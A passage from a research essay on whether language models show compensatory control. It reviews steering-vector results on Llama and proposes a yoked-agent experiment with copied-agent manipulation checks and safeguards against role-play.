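Steering towards a lack of control changed the manipulation check far more than writing did, but the desire for predictability did not rise at any strength. It fell at the strongest setting, although nearly a quarter of the answers there were unusable. Steering towards being in control reduced the desire for predictability, as the theory predicts. This reduction accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two directions at moderate strength (5.22 versus 4.73). Without the unsteered condition for comparison, that difference would have seemed to support compensatory control.

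Even that partial support is doubtful, because the steering vector also captured the topics of the stories and the wording of the instructions. Fan thinks it may track these at least as much as any feeling. Llama was also playing other people throughout, so the experiment mainly tests how well it predicts them.

### How to build a direct test

No published experiment seems to have taken control away from a model acting as itself and then measured its preference for hierarchy or order. Researchers could adapt the design that Seligman and Maier used with dogs. Agents in one group would work on a task whose results were somewhat unpredictable but still depended on their actions. Each agent in a second group would get the same sequence of successes and failures as a partner in the first group, regardless of its own actions. A third group would do a neutral task.

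The manipulation check could be better than any in the human studies, where questions about control could disturb the main measure or come too late. Researchers can avoid this problem by copying an agent mid-session. One copy would estimate its chance of success if it acted and if it did not, both on the task and in other areas, to show whether the loss of control had spread. Another copy, which never saw those questions, would complete the main measure. The researchers could also read the "desperate" and "calm" vectors as a rough counterpart to checking people's mood.

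For the main measure, each agent would choose between options unrelated to the first task, such as joining a team with a coordinator or a team of equals, after learning that both kinds perform equally well. Some agents would also learn that the coordinated team was chaotic in practice. If a loss of control made the orderly team more attractive and the chaotic one less so, as Friesen found with people, the agents would seem to want order and not just someone in charge. A questionnaire such as *AuAu* (2026), which includes statements about society needing more order and predictability, would be easier to use, but agreeing with a statement has no consequences for the agent.

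The main danger in these experiments is role-play. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025), a few prompts with a conspiratorial outlook made models agree with conspiracy theories, while their answers to unrelated questions hardly changed. A model told that it lacks control might play a helpless person just as readily. Experimenters should therefore take control away from the agents without telling them, and ask separate copies of the models to guess the expected result. An effect that appeared only in models that could guess it would suggest imitation.

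To test for a shared mechanism, researchers could follow the logic of Kay's pill experiment and hold the "desperate" vector at its normal level while taking control away from an agent. If the preference for order then disappeared, and if choosing order lowered the vector in agents where it was not held fixed, something in the model would be playing part of the role that anxiety is supposed to play in people. The experiment would need many different tasks and several models, because a thousand runs of one prompt are more like one participant answering a thousand times than a thousand participants.
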